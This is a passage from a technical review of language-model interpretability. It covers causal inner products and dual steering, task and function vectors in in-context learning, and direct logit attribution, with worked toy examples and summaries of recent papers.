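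Nothing in the training objective picks out an inner product at this layer. One can replace every h with Ah and every u_t with A⁻ᵀu_t, and the model's probabilities, which are all that the objective depends on, stay the same. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore start from what a good intervention should do. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and English-to-French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't be French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is one for which

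w_Wᵀ M w_Z = 0

whenever W and Z are causally separable concepts with functionals w_W and w_Z. The displacement Mw_W then raises the log-odds of W and leaves those of Z unchanged. Given enough separable concepts to span the space, they prove that Mw_W also matches the direction between contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England".

Finding M concept by concept would take thousands of concepts, so they add an assumption about the vocabulary. If one draws a word uniformly at random, its value on one concept should be independent of its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French, for example, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. (The proof only needs the two values to be uncorrelated.) This narrows M down to a family with d free scale factors, one for each dimension. They have no principle for setting the factors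 and take the simplest choice,

M = Cov(u)⁻¹

the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a vocabulary has four words, with unembedding vectors u_king = (0, 0), u_queen = (1, 0), u_roi = (1, 1) and u_reine = (2, 1). The functional for gender is (1, 0) and the one for French is (1, 1). Adding the gender functional to an activation raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by 1. The inverse covariance matrix of the four vectors has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8), and multiplying it by the gender functional gives the displacement (4, −4). Adding this displacement instead raises the gender log-odds by 4 and leaves the French log-odds unchanged.

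Park, Choe and Veitch tested the idea on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. In their poster, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, the estimate of each concept's functional is the rescaled average difference over its word pairs. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the results, concepts such as gender, translation and country–capital had linear representations, and separable concepts were orthogonal under the causal inner product. One relation, between a part and its whole, had no linear representation. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the same inner product to concepts in different languages and notes that it is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors, by multiplying each one by Cov(u)^(−1/2), and then taking ordinary dot products.

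The orthogonality is weak evidence that M captures the structure of concepts. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that it appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Lee and colleagues add that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal without any causal separability. Pairs that should not be orthogonal, such as English-to-French and English-to-Russian, are therefore more informative than pairs that should be.

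The objection applies less strongly to using M for steering. At the last layer, adding Mw_W changes the reading of w_Z by exactly w_ZᵀMw_W. If that number is close to zero, the side effect on Z is small, regardless of why the number is small.

### Dual steering

Adding a vector can change unrelated probabilities even if it preserves every unrelated log-odds ratio, because the softmax normalizes all the logits together. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the context "He is my", which the model might continue with "father", "mother" or "friend". An ideal change from male to female would move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend".

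They start from a probe that gives the probability of the target concept as σ(w·h + b), where σ is the logistic function, and look for the smallest change to the output that brings the reading w·h to a chosen value c. Minimising the Euclidean distance from the starting activation h₀ gives h₀ + tw, which is the usual method of adding the probe. They call this Euclidean steering and object that it adds an element of V* to an element of V. They instead minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new output distributions, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

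The solution uses the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's probabilities:

φ(h) = Σ_t P(t | h) u_t

This average lies in the same space as the functionals, so adding w to it is legitimate. Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that if some h with w·h = c minimises KL(P_h₀ ‖ P_h), then

φ(h) = φ(h₀) + tw

for some number t. The proof is short. Up to a constant, the divergence equals log Z(h) − φ(h₀)·h, where Z is the softmax's normaliser, and the gradient of log Z is φ(h). At the minimum, φ(h) − φ(h₀) can have no component along the set w·h = c, so it must be parallel to w.

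Suppose "father", "mother" and "friend" have unembedding vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the model initially assigns them probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The functional w = (1, 0) gives the log-odds of "mother" against "father". Reversing the odds from 1:7 to 7:1 raises the log-odds by about 3.89.

- Euclidean steering adds (3.89, 0), which raises the logit of "friend" as much as that of "mother". The probabilities become 0.05, 0.32 and 0.64, so "friend" is now the likeliest word.
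- Dual steering moves φ along (1, 0). The second coordinate of φ is simply the probability of "friend", which therefore stays at 0.2, and the result is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The activation itself has moved by (3.89, −1.95).

The causal inner product also does well in this example. It gives the direction Cov(u)⁻¹w, which is proportional to (1, −0.5) and leads to the same endpoint, but only because the example exactly reverses the odds. Halfway there, the probability of "friend" has risen to 0.27, while the curved dual path keeps it at 0.2 throughout.

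The second part of the theorem covers concepts with many word pairs and requires that the distribution factorises, meaning that the odds between the two words are the same for every pair, such as "mother" against "father" and "aunt" against "uncle". Dual steering then also minimises the change in the off-target distribution, which consists of the total probability of each pair and the probability of each neutral word. Real distributions may not factorise, but the first part of the theorem doesn't require them to.

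In practice, Park and colleagues follow the path in small steps. At each step they solve

(Cov[u | h] + αI) v = w

and move the activation a short way along v. The covariance is again that of the unembedding vectors, but weighted by the model's current probabilities. If all tokens were equally likely, it would be the same matrix as in the causal inner product, so without the term αI dual steering amounts to a causal inner product that adapts to the current prediction. The term αI deals with very confident predictions. If the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains no variation in the direction of "mother", and without αI the equation has no solution. A large α makes v nearly parallel to w, which brings back Euclidean steering.

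The researchers compared the two methods on Gemma-3-4B, a language model, and MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. For Gemma, they took last-layer vectors from ordinary web text and steered them along four concepts, three of them changes of verb form and the fourth a change from English to French. For MetaCLIP-2, a fixed set of images served as the vocabulary. Both methods brought the target concept's probability close to 1, but Euclidean steering often gave probability to unrelated outputs on the way. For example, when Euclidean steering changed the next word after "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and" from "maintain" to "maintains", much of the probability temporarily went to "to". When it moved "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, an image with both a cat and a dog temporarily became the top match.

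Dual steering preserved the off-target distribution better on all three measures, which were the total probability of the word pairs, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution and the change in its ranking. The advantage in KL divergence is expected, because dual steering minimises it. The better preserved rankings are more persuasive, because the method doesn't target them directly.

The experiments also exposed a weakness in the theorem's assumption about the probe. After dual steering, the target concept was typically less probable than in natural contexts with the same probe reading. The probe therefore predicts the concept less reliably after an intervention has moved the activation.

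### A family of hypotheses

Yao and colleagues classify claims within the linear representation hypothesis by the changes of coordinates under which they remain true. The claim that "king" and "queen" differ by the same displacement as "man" and "woman" remains true under any invertible linear map A, and even under a shift of the origin. So does the claim that some functional with a constant term can read gender, provided that the functional is transformed by its own rule. Neither claim depends on lengths or angles. But researchers often support such claims with cosines, which only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve, or with the size of an intervention, which only rotations and reflections preserve. Yao and colleagues want researchers to specify the kind of object they are describing, the procedure that produces it, the property they claim it has and the changes of coordinates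 under which that property holds.

Difference in means produces a displacement δ, and using δ as a probe converts it into a functional through the ordinary dot product. Changing coordinates by a matrix A changes the reading to (Aδ)·(Ah), which generally differs from δ·h. The penalty on large weights in ridge and logistic regression depends on ordinary length. Refitting either one after a general change of coordinates therefore yields a different probe, rather than the old probe expressed in the new coordinates.

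Yao and colleagues also find studies that switch from one mathematical object to another partway through. In their study of how models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues estimated one difference in means and used it in two interventions. They added it to activations at full length, and they separately normalised it and removed its direction from activations. Both interventions worked, but the first depends on the vector's length and the second only on its direction. Yao and colleagues therefore think the combined conclusion about "a single refusal direction" goes beyond what either experiment supports.

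Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact like any other. But they argue that this fact concerns those weights and needs checking across training runs before anyone generalises from it. In an attention head, for example, multiplying the first coordinate of every query by ten and dividing that of every key by ten leaves all the attention scores unchanged, if one ignores the rotations that many models use to encode position. It does change the cosines between keys, so those cosines can't be a property of what the model computes. The case for relying on geometry is stronger in the residual stream, because normalisation divides by a length computed from the stream's own coordinates. Ordinary length therefore affects the computation, but it doesn't follow that a probe's weights are the best vector to add.

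### What difference the choice makes

The most common steering vectors are differences between mean activations, which are already displacements and need no conversion. Park and colleagues found that Euclidean steering does well with these vectors. It preserved the total probability of the word pairs for several concepts and kept the off-target KL divergence low, though the ranking of unrelated words could still shift considerably.

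The distinction between V and V* does not predict every result. Park and colleagues also ran dual steering with the difference in mean activations, which adds a displacement to φ, the reverse of the mismatch they criticise. This still preserved off-target behaviour better overall than Euclidean steering. The swaps with the Jacobian lens also used a functional's weights as directions to add, and often changed the model's answer as intended. A mismatch between the two spaces does not necessarily make an intervention fail, but it is a reason to measure side effects.

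The strength of an intervention can be predictable without any special geometry. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) studies plain addition, h + αv, for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at five depths from 20 to 95 per cent of the network. It splits the first-order effect into the three factors in its title, and its predicted KL divergence closely matches the measured one across intervention strengths. But choosing M requires separating the intended change from side effects, and the total divergence combines them.

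Park and colleagues' theorem covers only vectors that feed directly into a softmax, and their experiments on Gemma used the last layer. Most steering takes place in the middle layers, and they leave the right geometry for those layers to future work. The causal inner product has the same limit. Haufe's conversion needs only recorded activations and works at any layer. A researcher with a probe at a middle layer can therefore add w and Σw in turn, scaled to produce the same change in the reading, and compare their effects on the output.

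## How do functionals relate to the task vectors found in in-context learning?

Consider the prompt

Japan: Tokyo; Chile: Santiago; France: Paris; Egypt:

The prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:" never states a task, yet a capable language model continues it with "Cairo". Researchers call this ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, in-context learning. In 2023 and 2024, two groups found that a single vector can replace the examples. When they inserted it into the model's activations on a prompt that contained only a new query, such as "Egypt:", the model still carried out the task. A task-identity probe also concerns the current task, but it can identify that task correctly from activations that would not make the model perform it.

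### Extracting a task from a prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced task vectors in 2023. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Give the model several examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Peru:".
2. Record the residual-stream vector at the final colon in one layer.
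3. Run the model on a prompt that contains only the real query, "Egypt:", and overwrite the vector at its final colon, in the same layer, with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation.

The dummy query keeps the real answer out of the vector. A vector recorded after "Egypt:" might already contain "Cairo", so inserting it would be weak evidence that it represents the task. Inserting the vector also overwrites any information about Egypt at the colon, but later attention heads can still copy that information from the position of "Egypt". Hendel and colleagues found that the inserted vector restored the task without any examples in the prompt, and that vectors from the middle layers worked best. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the recovery was partial.

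Todd and colleagues built their function vectors in 2024 from the outputs of attention heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, set out the method. For each head, one averages its output at the final token over many prompts for the same task that the model answers correctly. Call this average ā. One then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that they no longer define a task ("Japan: Paris; Chile: Tokyo; France: Santiago; Egypt:"), and measures how far each head can repair the damage:

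effect = P("Cairo" | shuffled prompt, head's output set to ā) − P("Cairo" | shuffled prompt)

A small set of heads scored highly across Todd and colleagues' tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs,

v = Σ ā

In models of about 7 billion parameters, they used 20 heads and added v to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. Adding v while the model processed an unrelated prompt caused it to perform the task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes this result for GPT-J.

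Researchers can choose and combine the heads in other ways. *Attention Mean Fields* ranks heads by how much their average output on a task's prompts differs from their expected output on ordinary text. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, use all the heads and form a separate vector for every layer. They train a weight for each head so that the vectors restore the correct answers on shuffled prompts. In their tests, the earlier methods failed on small models that learn numerical functions from pairs of x and f(x). Training the weights can show that some combination of head outputs is enough to install a task, but the model itself may rely on a different combination.

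*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds that some of the heads that contribute to a function vector lower the right answer's logit. In one of these heads, almost all of the negative contribution came from attending to the answers in the examples. An output functional for the answer can therefore be negative on part of a function vector even though the whole vector helps the model give that answer.

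### Installing a task and recognising one

A small example shows what would connect a task vector to a task-identity probe. Suppose four coordinates of the residual stream indicate that the country is Egypt, that the task is capitals, that the task is currencies, and that the text mentions many cities. Two neurons in a later MLP compute

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1), which raises the logit of "Cairo"

max(0, h₁ + h₃ − 1), which raises the logit of "pound"

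The state on the bare prompt "Egypt:" is (1, 0, 0, 0), and both neurons output zero. Adding the task vector (0, 1, 0, 0) makes the first neuron output 1, and the model favours "Cairo". The vector contains nothing about Cairo. If the query were "Peru:", adding the same vector would make the model favour "Lima", provided the model has a neuron for that pair.

A probe with the weights (0, 1, 0, 0) outputs 1 when the task is capitals and 0 when it is currencies. Like the task vector, it does not give the answer. A probe with the weights (0, 0, 0, 1) might be just as accurate on prompts with examples, because examples of capitals include cities. But adding (0, 0, 0, 1) to the bare prompt would have no effect, since neither neuron uses the fourth coordinate.

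A vector extracted from real examples would probably contain both parts, (0, 1, 0, 1). It installs the task, and both probes read 1 on it, although only the second coordinate does the work. What links a probe to a task vector is therefore a later component whose own input weights respond to the direction that the probe reads. The component must also combine the task with the query, which the neuron here does by staying at zero until both are present. (Tracing such components in a real model is a matter of circuit analysis.)

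### Readable everywhere, transferable in few places

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of representation in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They wrote their examples as questions and answers, marked "Q:" and "A:", so that the same formatting tokens recurred in every task. At each of these tokens they fitted linear decoders, with one functional per task, to tell 14 simple tasks apart. The decoders were almost perfect at all the formatting tokens, compared with about 7 per cent accuracy for guessing. Accuracy stayed high on a subset of tasks that shared their vocabulary, though differences in vocabulary, like the fourth coordinate in the toy example, might explain part of the success on the full set.

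They then took the vector at each formatting token and used it to overwrite the vector at the corresponding token of a prompt without examples. Only the vector from the colon just before the answer reliably restored the task. For most tasks, the others restored almost nothing. Results in Qwen3 models were broadly similar, though the vector from the "Q" token also had some success. Li and colleagues attribute this to tasks in which the answer can begin with the same token as the query.

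A failed transfer from an earlier token has at least two possible explanations. The vector may lack information that later layers use, or those layers may not read the task from that position. Li and colleagues partly restored the task by moving the vector from the colon after "Q" to the final colon, which suggests that position explains some of the failures. Decoders fitted at other tokens also worked on the vectors at the final colon, so the information that decoders can read overlaps with the information that transfers the task.

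For 12 of the 14 tasks, task vectors improved with more examples, roughly tracking the model's own accuracy. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. On these two tasks, even with 32 examples, the task vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the model reached with the examples in its prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires intermediate steps, and that either the model doesn't condense these steps into one vector or inserting the vector cannot restart them.

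The effect of a transferred vector could also be short-lived. Li and colleagues used prompts that asked for several answers in a row, each to a different kind of question. Inserting the vector from the final colon restored only the first subtask. Transferable vectors for the later subtasks formed at the commas before their answers, but inserting only these vectors did not fully restore the later subtasks. For some other tasks, such as certain operations on a whole list, a single vector supported several words of output. Steering a model through a mixed task may therefore require a new intervention at each subtask boundary, even if a probe can identify the overall task throughout.

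The vector for a subtask also depends on the subtasks around it. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the vector for finding an antonym was close to but distinct from the vector for finding an antonym as the first of several subtasks, although both produced the same kind of answer. The difference may reflect the vocabulary of the later subtasks or information the model will need for them.

### Examples and instructions

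An instruction can also specify the capital task, as in "Map a country to its capital city: Egypt:". If the model has one representation of the task, instructions and examples should both produce it. Davidson and colleagues tested this by extracting function vectors from instructions. They asked a large Llama model to write candidate instructions for about 50 tasks and kept the five best for each. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they instead replaced the instructions with three kinds of uninformative text: tokens sampled to be about as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks.

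On prompts with no instructions or examples, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models. But they came from largely different heads than the vectors built from examples, so the two mechanisms are mostly separate, with a shared part. Of the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples, only 7 coincided in the Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters, and only 4 in the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion. Even 4 is far more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 8-billion model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

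Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone. This could mean that they hold complementary information, but some of the benefit may come from the stronger intervention, because in a control, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases.

The heads chosen with instructions and those chosen with examples were also not interchangeable. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs over the other. Vectors from heads chosen with instructions but averaged over examples usually did better than the reverse. Heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to play a minor role in learning from examples, while heads that matter for examples seem less useful for instructions.

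Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, generally produce poor instruction vectors. Davidson and colleagues inserted vectors from the instruction-trained versions into the base models. Accuracy rose substantially in three base models, to near the level that the same vectors reached in the trained versions, but the two Llama 3.2 models showed little or no benefit. The later layers of the three models that improved could apparently use a task signal that those models rarely generate from instructions. A probe fitted on a base model's response to instructions could therefore miss a direction to which the model would respond.

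Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, find more in common between the two kinds of prompt by looking for heads whose output describes the task in words. They identify these "lexical task heads" by applying the logit lens to the output of individual heads, which amounts to applying the functional u_t of every token t. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 yields "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which contains neither "city" nor "cities". For questions about which company makes a product, the same head yields "companies". The functional for "cities", applied to this head's output, therefore serves as a task-identity probe that needs no fitting.

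On average over 17 tasks, 73 per cent of the lexical task heads were shared between instructions and examples. The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if at least one of its top ten tokens came from a list of task words on at least 10 per cent of the correctly answered prompts. Yang and colleagues ran a more persuasive test of what the heads' outputs do. They averaged the outputs over either instruction prompts or example prompts, scaled them up and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not. Depending on the task, the heads accounted for between 10 and 90 per cent of performance.

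With more examples in the prompt, more lexical task heads became active and their outputs grew larger. For 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active heads or the size of their outputs rose with accuracy. Replacing the heads' outputs on failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones repaired some of the failures. A model can therefore represent the right task too weakly to perform it, so the magnitude of a task functional's value can matter as well as its sign.

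### Task vectors as averages and probabilities

In trained language models, nobody knows the true set of tasks. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, avoid this problem by training small transformers on artificial sequences. In one experiment, each task is a Markov chain, a table that gives the probabilities of the next token for each current token. The model sees a sequence and has to infer which table produced it. The task vector for table k is defined for long sequences as

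θ_k = average activation under table k − average activation over all tables

The difference between two task vectors is therefore a difference in class means. For most layers and positions, the activations are close to

h ≈ overall average + Σ_k β_k θ_k + a vector for the current token

where the coefficients β_k are never negative and add up to one. As the sequence grows, they closely follow the posterior probabilities of the tables, meaning the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to them given the tokens so far.

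Suppose there are three tables, with task vectors (2, 0), (−1, √3) and (−1, −√3), and that the tokens so far are 6 : 3 : 1 as likely under the first, second and third. If the tables were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Leaving aside the overall average and the current token, the activation is 0.6θ₁ + 0.3θ₂ + 0.1θ₃, or about (0.8, 0.35). The functional with weights (1/3, 0) and constant 1/3 recovers the first coefficient:

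1/3 + 0.8/3 = 0.6

This functional is a task-identity probe whose output is a probability, equal to 1 on the first task vector and 0 on the other two. Its weights point along θ₁ here because the three vectors form an equilateral triangle. In a less regular triangle they generally would not, because the functional must still be 0 on both of the other vectors. The best probe for a task therefore depends on which other tasks it must rule out, whereas a task vector's effect depends on the components that respond to it.

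Yan and colleagues also checked that the model uses these coefficients. They replaced the coefficients with random ones and compared the model's output with the predictions implied by the new mixture. In the Markov model, the average KL divergence between output and predictions was 0.23 without the intervention and 0.06 with it. It was 0.14 to 0.20 when they used vectors that spanned the same plane but assigned the wrong corners to the tasks. In this small model, one can therefore read the inferred task with a functional and set it with a vector in the same coordinates, and the output changes as expected.

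### Only in the middle layers

A late activation that differs between tasks may differ only because the model is about to produce different tokens. To separate the two, Yan and colleagues regressed the activations of the six-layer Markov model on the task label, the current token and the model's output logits. This reverses the usual direction of a probe. For each of the three, they report a partial R², the share of the variance left unexplained by the other two that it accounts for:

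partial R² = (R² with all three − R² without it) / (1 − R² without it)

For example, if the token and logits together explain 90 per cent of the variance and adding the task label raises this to 97 per cent, the label adds only 7 percentage points, but its partial R² is 0.7 because it explains 7 of the remaining 10 points.

| Layer (numbered 0 to 5) | Task label | Current token | Output logits |
|---|---|---|---|
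| 0–1 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.04–0.05 |
| 2 | about 0.70 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The task label has a nearly independent direction only in layers 2 and 3. In later layers, much of what distinguishes the tasks also shows up in the logits. Some of this overlap is inevitable because the logits are computed from the last activation. The experiment covers only one small model with three tasks, but the result fits what Hendel and colleagues found, that task vectors work best in the middle layers of language models. It also suggests checking whether task-identity probes in late layers add information beyond the output logits.

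### Is there one representation of a task?

The small Markov model provides the strongest evidence for a single vector. Three ways of estimating its task vectors, one of which used no labels, agreed closely and gave the same results when the vectors were inserted. Yang and colleagues found similar evidence in language models, where head outputs from instructions and from examples were interchangeable.

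Yet even the small models used more than one representation once their training included enough different tasks. Yan and colleagues trained them on three common tasks, which made up 90 per cent of the data, and on up to about a thousand rare ones. Models trained on many rare tasks could also perform new ones, by tracking statistics such as how often one token followed another. This information was represented almost at right angles to the task vectors. In the Markov model, removing the task-vector subspace eliminated all of the model's gain from context on the common tasks but only 13 per cent of its gain on new tasks. Removing a subspace at right angles to it eliminated 2 per cent of the gain on the common tasks and nearly 100 per cent on new ones. A probe fitted to familiar tasks could therefore miss how the model represents an unfamiliar one, even when the model performs it well.

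Yan and colleagues found related patterns in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. As examples accumulated, the representations of prompts for familiar word tasks moved towards the matching task vector, while those of prompts for unnatural variants of the tasks stayed nearly at right angles to all of the vectors. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read statements by one of three personas, the coefficient of the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95 over 128 statements. They did not intervene on these models, so it is unknown whether the coefficients control the output as they do in the small models.

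The 73 per cent overlap between lexical task heads is compatible with the overlap of 4 or 7 heads out of 20 between function vectors. Yang and colleagues chose heads by the words in their outputs, whereas Davidson and colleagues chose them by their effect on the answer. The heads that describe a task may be largely the same for both kinds of prompt even if the heads that act on it differ. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation. Even if one exists, it would not account for everything the model uses, because the two kinds of prompt rely on different influential heads, and transferable vectors form at particular tokens and may cover only one subtask.

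The evidence suggests that language models represent a task with several partial representations that share some content, rather than with a single vector. Successfully installing a task with a vector cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because vectors with different contents can have the same effect, as (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) do in the toy model. A stricter test would fit a task-identity probe on prompts with examples, apply it unchanged to instructions, and check whether changing the probe's output changes performance equally in both kinds of prompt.

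## What does a functional reveal about the computation that sets its value?

The functional u_she − u_he measures the difference between a model's logits for "she" and "he", but its value alone does not show which parts of the network produced it. Because the residual stream is a running sum and the functional is linear, the value splits into one contribution from each attention head and MLP. This split, called direct logit attribution, takes little compute and is exact for a given prompt. However, it attributes information to the last component that wrote it, even if that component copied it from elsewhere.

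### Splitting the value into contributions

Before the final normalisation, the last residual vector is the embedding e plus the outputs o_k of all the heads and m_l of all the MLPs:

x = e + Σ_k o_k + Σ_l m_l

RMSNorm divides this vector by the root mean square of its entries, ρ, and multiplies each entry by a learned scale. One can fold the scale into the functional by multiplying each entry of u_she − u_he by the matching scale, which gives weights w. The logit difference is then

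(w·e + Σ_k w·o_k + Σ_l w·m_l) / ρ

and each term, divided by ρ, is the contribution of one component.

In the toy case, suppose w = (2, 0), the embedding is (0.1, 0.5), the only head outputs (0.9, −0.4) and the only MLP outputs (−0.2, 0.2). The last three vectors add up to (0.8, 0.3), so ρ is about 0.60. The embedding contributes 0.33, the head 2.98 and the MLP −0.66, for a total of 2.65.

All the terms are divided by the same ρ, so on a single prompt ρ affects neither their signs nor their relative sizes. But ρ depends on every component. Without the MLP, the vector would be (1.0, 0.1), ρ would rise to 0.71, and the logit difference would be 2.81. Removing the MLP therefore raises the value by only 0.17, even though its contribution is −0.66. The gap is usually smaller in a real model, which has hundreds of components, but even at the last layer a component's contribution is not the same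 as the effect of removing it.

A head's contribution splits further, by source token. With the recorded attention weights a_ij, it equals

Σ_j a_ij (W_OVᵀw)·x_j

before division by ρ, which is the pullback from observable propagation applied to a real prompt. Each x_j is again a sum of outputs from earlier layers, so one can continue backwards through the heads. An MLP interrupts the chain because its output is not linear in its input. The same method works for a probe in a middle layer. If the probe reads the stream before normalisation, its value is the sum of the contributions from the embedding and the earlier components, plus the probe's constant, with no divisor.

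### A worked case

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses this split to study a task that a model cannot have memorised. The prompts list sentences with invented labels, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after compliments, then give a new sentence to label. The functional is the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other. It is measured in nats (natural-log units), so a margin of 1 nat means that the correct label is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, the contributions added up to the model's own margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats. Since the formula is an identity, this only confirms that every component was recorded correctly.

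On prompts with twelve examples, the average margin was 0.68. Gao and Gao also report how each contribution changed under what they call the exact class flip, which lowered the margin by 1.33 nats and so made the model favour the other label. (The change is the same size as the one they report for replacing the new sentence with one of the other class.)

| Component | Contribution to the margin | Change under the class flip |
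|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Late MLPs | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.68 | −1.33 |

In other experiments, Gao and Gao moved activations between closely matched prompts and found that most of the work happens before the last six layers of attention, although this table alone would suggest that those layers compute the answer. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the vector at the label that follows it. The vector at "bar" then holds both the label's identity and the fact that it followed a complaint. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads, mostly in layers 21 to 29, attend to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy their identity. The heads in layers 30 to 35 mostly pass on what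 the reader heads copied. About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, write against the most recent label.

Another signal controls whether the readers copy anything. Until a label repeats, they attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, which carries no label. When a label repeats, earlier heads add a direction to the stream that makes the first token match the readers' queries less well, so their attention moves to the labels.

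The answer thus comes from the readers, but later components do most of the writing to the residual stream. Attention layers 21 to 29 together contribute only 0.14 nats directly. Yet replacing the outputs of just twenty readers with their averages lowered the margin by 0.74, while doing the same to twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. A large direct contribution can also overstate a component's effect. Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven largest direct writers in the last layers would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured drop was 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero.

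Replacing the readers' output with their output on a matched prompt with the class flipped lowered the margin by 1.08 nats when the labels were invented words. This was 60 per cent of the effect of changing the whole prompt. Freezing the inputs of the attention heads in layers 30 to 35 reduced the effect to 0.81 nats, and also freezing the inputs of the MLPs in those layers reduced it to 0.39. So about a quarter of the readers' effect passed through later heads, two fifths passed through later MLPs, and the rest went directly to the logits. In Llama-3.2-3B, freezing the later inputs did not reduce the effect at all, so the same functional can get its value by different routes in different models.

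Some important information is never expressed as a preference between labels. Two heads, in layers 22 and 23, write the class of the new sentence into the stream, where the readers' queries use it. Transferring these heads' outputs reproduced 40 per cent of the effect of switching to a new sentence of the other class. For each reader, Gao and Gao took the average difference between its keys for the two classes and pulled it back through the query matrix. This gives a functional on the stream that measures how much better the query matches one class than the other. The space spanned by these functionals contained 64 per cent of what the two heads wrote, compared with 4 per cent for a random space of the same dimension. An output functional suits the last step of the computation, but earlier steps need functionals taken from the components that read them.

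Direct attribution explained why the circuit has so many heads. No head in Qwen contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven. Fourteen heads accounted for half of the change under the flip, and 46 accounted for 80 per cent.

### What the functionals alone predict

Direct attribution requires running the model on prompts. Dunefsky and Cohan asked how much one can predict about GPT-Neo-1.3B from the functionals themselves. They computed the functional of each attention head for "she" against "he" and for "her" against "him". If y is such a functional, a the attention weight and x the source vector, the head's direct contribution is

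a (y·x) = a ‖y‖ ‖x‖ cos(y, x)

If a and x are unknown, the best guess is that heads with a larger norm ‖y‖ contribute more. This was checked by using path patching to measure each head's average effect on pairs of prompts with male and female names. Head 14 in layer 17 is written as 17::14.

| Head | Norm, "she"/"he" | Patching effect | Norm, "her"/"him" | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17::14 | 236.2 | 5.00 | 159.2 | 2.95 |
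| 13::11 | 186.4 | 3.05 | 145.0 | 1.89 |
| 15::13 | 145.4 | 1.20 | 112.3 | 1.86 |
| 18::11 | 237.3 | not in top four (below 0.59) | 157.0 | not in top four (below 0.37) |

These four heads have the largest norms for both contrasts, and three of them are also among the four with the largest patching effects. The model has 384 heads, so two random sets of four would rarely share even one. Norms are therefore useful for shortlisting heads, but they are a poor guide to the size of an effect. For subject pronouns, the norm of 17::14 is 1.6 times that of 15::13, but its effect is 4.2 times as large.

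Head 18::11 shows that a functional's norm alone does not determine how much a head contributes. Dunefsky and Cohan suspect that the head's attention is the reason, but the head could also attend to the name when the residual stream there has only a small component along the direction the head reads. Splitting the head's contribution by source token would distinguish the two explanations. At the name, the attention weight a would be small under the first, and the dot product y·x would be small under the second.

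### Comparing two tasks

Functionals also let us compare tasks. Dunefsky and Cohan computed the cosine between the subject-pronoun and object-pronoun functionals for each of the four heads, and found 0.988 for 17::14, 0.983 for 18::11, 0.982 for 15::13 and 0.935 for 13::11. So each head reads nearly the same direction for both kinds of pronoun.

To predict how strongly a reading on one task implies a reading on another, they define the coupling coefficient from y₁ to y₂:

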